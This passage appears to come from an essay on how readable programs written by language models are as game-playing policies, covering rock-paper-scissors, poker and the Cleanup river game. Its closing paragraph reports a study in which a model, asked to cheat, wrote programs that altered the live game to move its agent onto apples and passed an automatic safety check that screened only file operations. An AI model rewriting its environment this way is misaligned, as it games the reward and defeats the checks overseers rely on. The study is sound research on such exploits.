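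After every throw, the program multiplies each predictor's score by 0.985 and adds 1 if that predictor guessed right. It then weights each predictor's next guess by its score raised to the fifth power. A predictor with a score of 40 has about 4.2 times as much weight as one with 30, since $(40/30)^5 \approx 4.2$. The program adds up the weights for each guess and throws whatever beats the guess with the highest total.

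This program best fits decomposability among Lipton's senses of transparency, because nearly every part has a meaning that a person can put into words. It isn't simulatable in practice, since a person would have to keep tallies for hundreds of move patterns and work out up to 32 fifth powers for a single throw. It also falls short on algorithmic transparency, because nobody can guarantee what the language model would write if asked again.

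A technician can still get an exact explanation of any throw by printing the votes. She might see that the program threw paper because the eight-move predictor forecast rock and outweighed everything else. She can then check the tallies behind that prediction and its score. These lead back to the moves the players made, whereas tracing Cicero's decisions led back to numbers from a neural network. She can't find out why the power is five rather than four, much as MYCIN's users couldn't find out why children shouldn't have tetracycline.

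She should read the code as well as the comments, which are the language model's own account of what it wrote. The comments call one predictor the most critical. This predictor simulates the opponent's model of the program: it picks whichever of five simpler predictors is doing best and looks up a forecast of the program's own throw. But when the best one is "reactive", the code looks for the entry `('ROCK',)` in a table that stores it as `'ROCK'`. The lookup finds nothing, so the predictor casts no vote.

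The best poker program has a similar flaw. If it holds a queen, the five cards left are two jacks, one queen and two kings, so the opponent has a queen with probability one fifth. The program instead starts from one third because it lists each type of card only once. Its opening comment also describes a "bravery" parameter, but the function that should adjust this parameter only records each player's seat.

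An advantage of readable code is that anyone who finds these mistakes can fix them in a minute, which nobody could do with a network's weights. But the mistakes also show that well-commented code can look more trustworthy than it is. Hennes and colleagues judged the programs' readability by their own inspection and didn't test whether other people could use the code to predict the next throw or find a planted mistake.

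Opponents can read code too. Someone with a copy of the rock-paper-scissors program could feed it the same moves and predict most of its throws, except those that depend on random choices, so its true exploitability may be close to 1,000. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) treats this openness as an advantage when agents benefit from cooperating. Two programs that can read each other might each cooperate only if the other's code does the same, which is hardly possible with network weights. In the paper, a language model reads the other agent's program and writes a reply to it.

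### Programs that share a river

In the game Cleanup, ten agents earn a point for every apple they pick, but apples grow only while a nearby river is clean enough. An agent that cleans the river loses a point, while everyone benefits. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had language models write one program for all ten agents and revise it three times after test games.

In one condition, the model received only the average reward. In the other, it also received measures such as how equally the agents shared the rewards and how late in the game they could still find apples. The extra measures raised the group's reward per step from 1.79 to 2.75 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 1.14 to 1.37 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each condition had only three runs, and for Gemini their ranges overlap. Gallego attributes the improvement to the ambiguity of the average, since a low average can mean either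 too little cleaning or too much, and the model can't tell from it which problem to correct.

The code makes this explanation easy to follow. In a program from the reward-only condition, four agents start cleaning when waste covers more than 15%, 20%, 40% and 45% of the river respectively, and the other six never clean. In a program written with the extra measures, the number of cleaners rises with the pollution. A reader can see from the code which agents will bear the burden of cleaning, which wasn't possible with Robot 2's thirty retreats in the warehouse.

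Gallego's experiments can't show whether the programs beat neural policies, because none of the comparison methods was a neural policy. One of those methods, a simple learning method that stores its values in a table, scored −0.16. The programs also had the full state of the game, including the position of every agent and every patch of waste.

That access caused another problem, because each program receives the running game itself, not a copy, and can change it as well as read it. When Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for ways to cheat, it wrote five programs that cheated. One put its agent directly onto apples and raised its reward from 104 to 1,000. All five passed the automatic safety check, which blocks operations such as opening files but not changes to the game. A person could spot the line that moves the agent, but only by reading the program before it runs.
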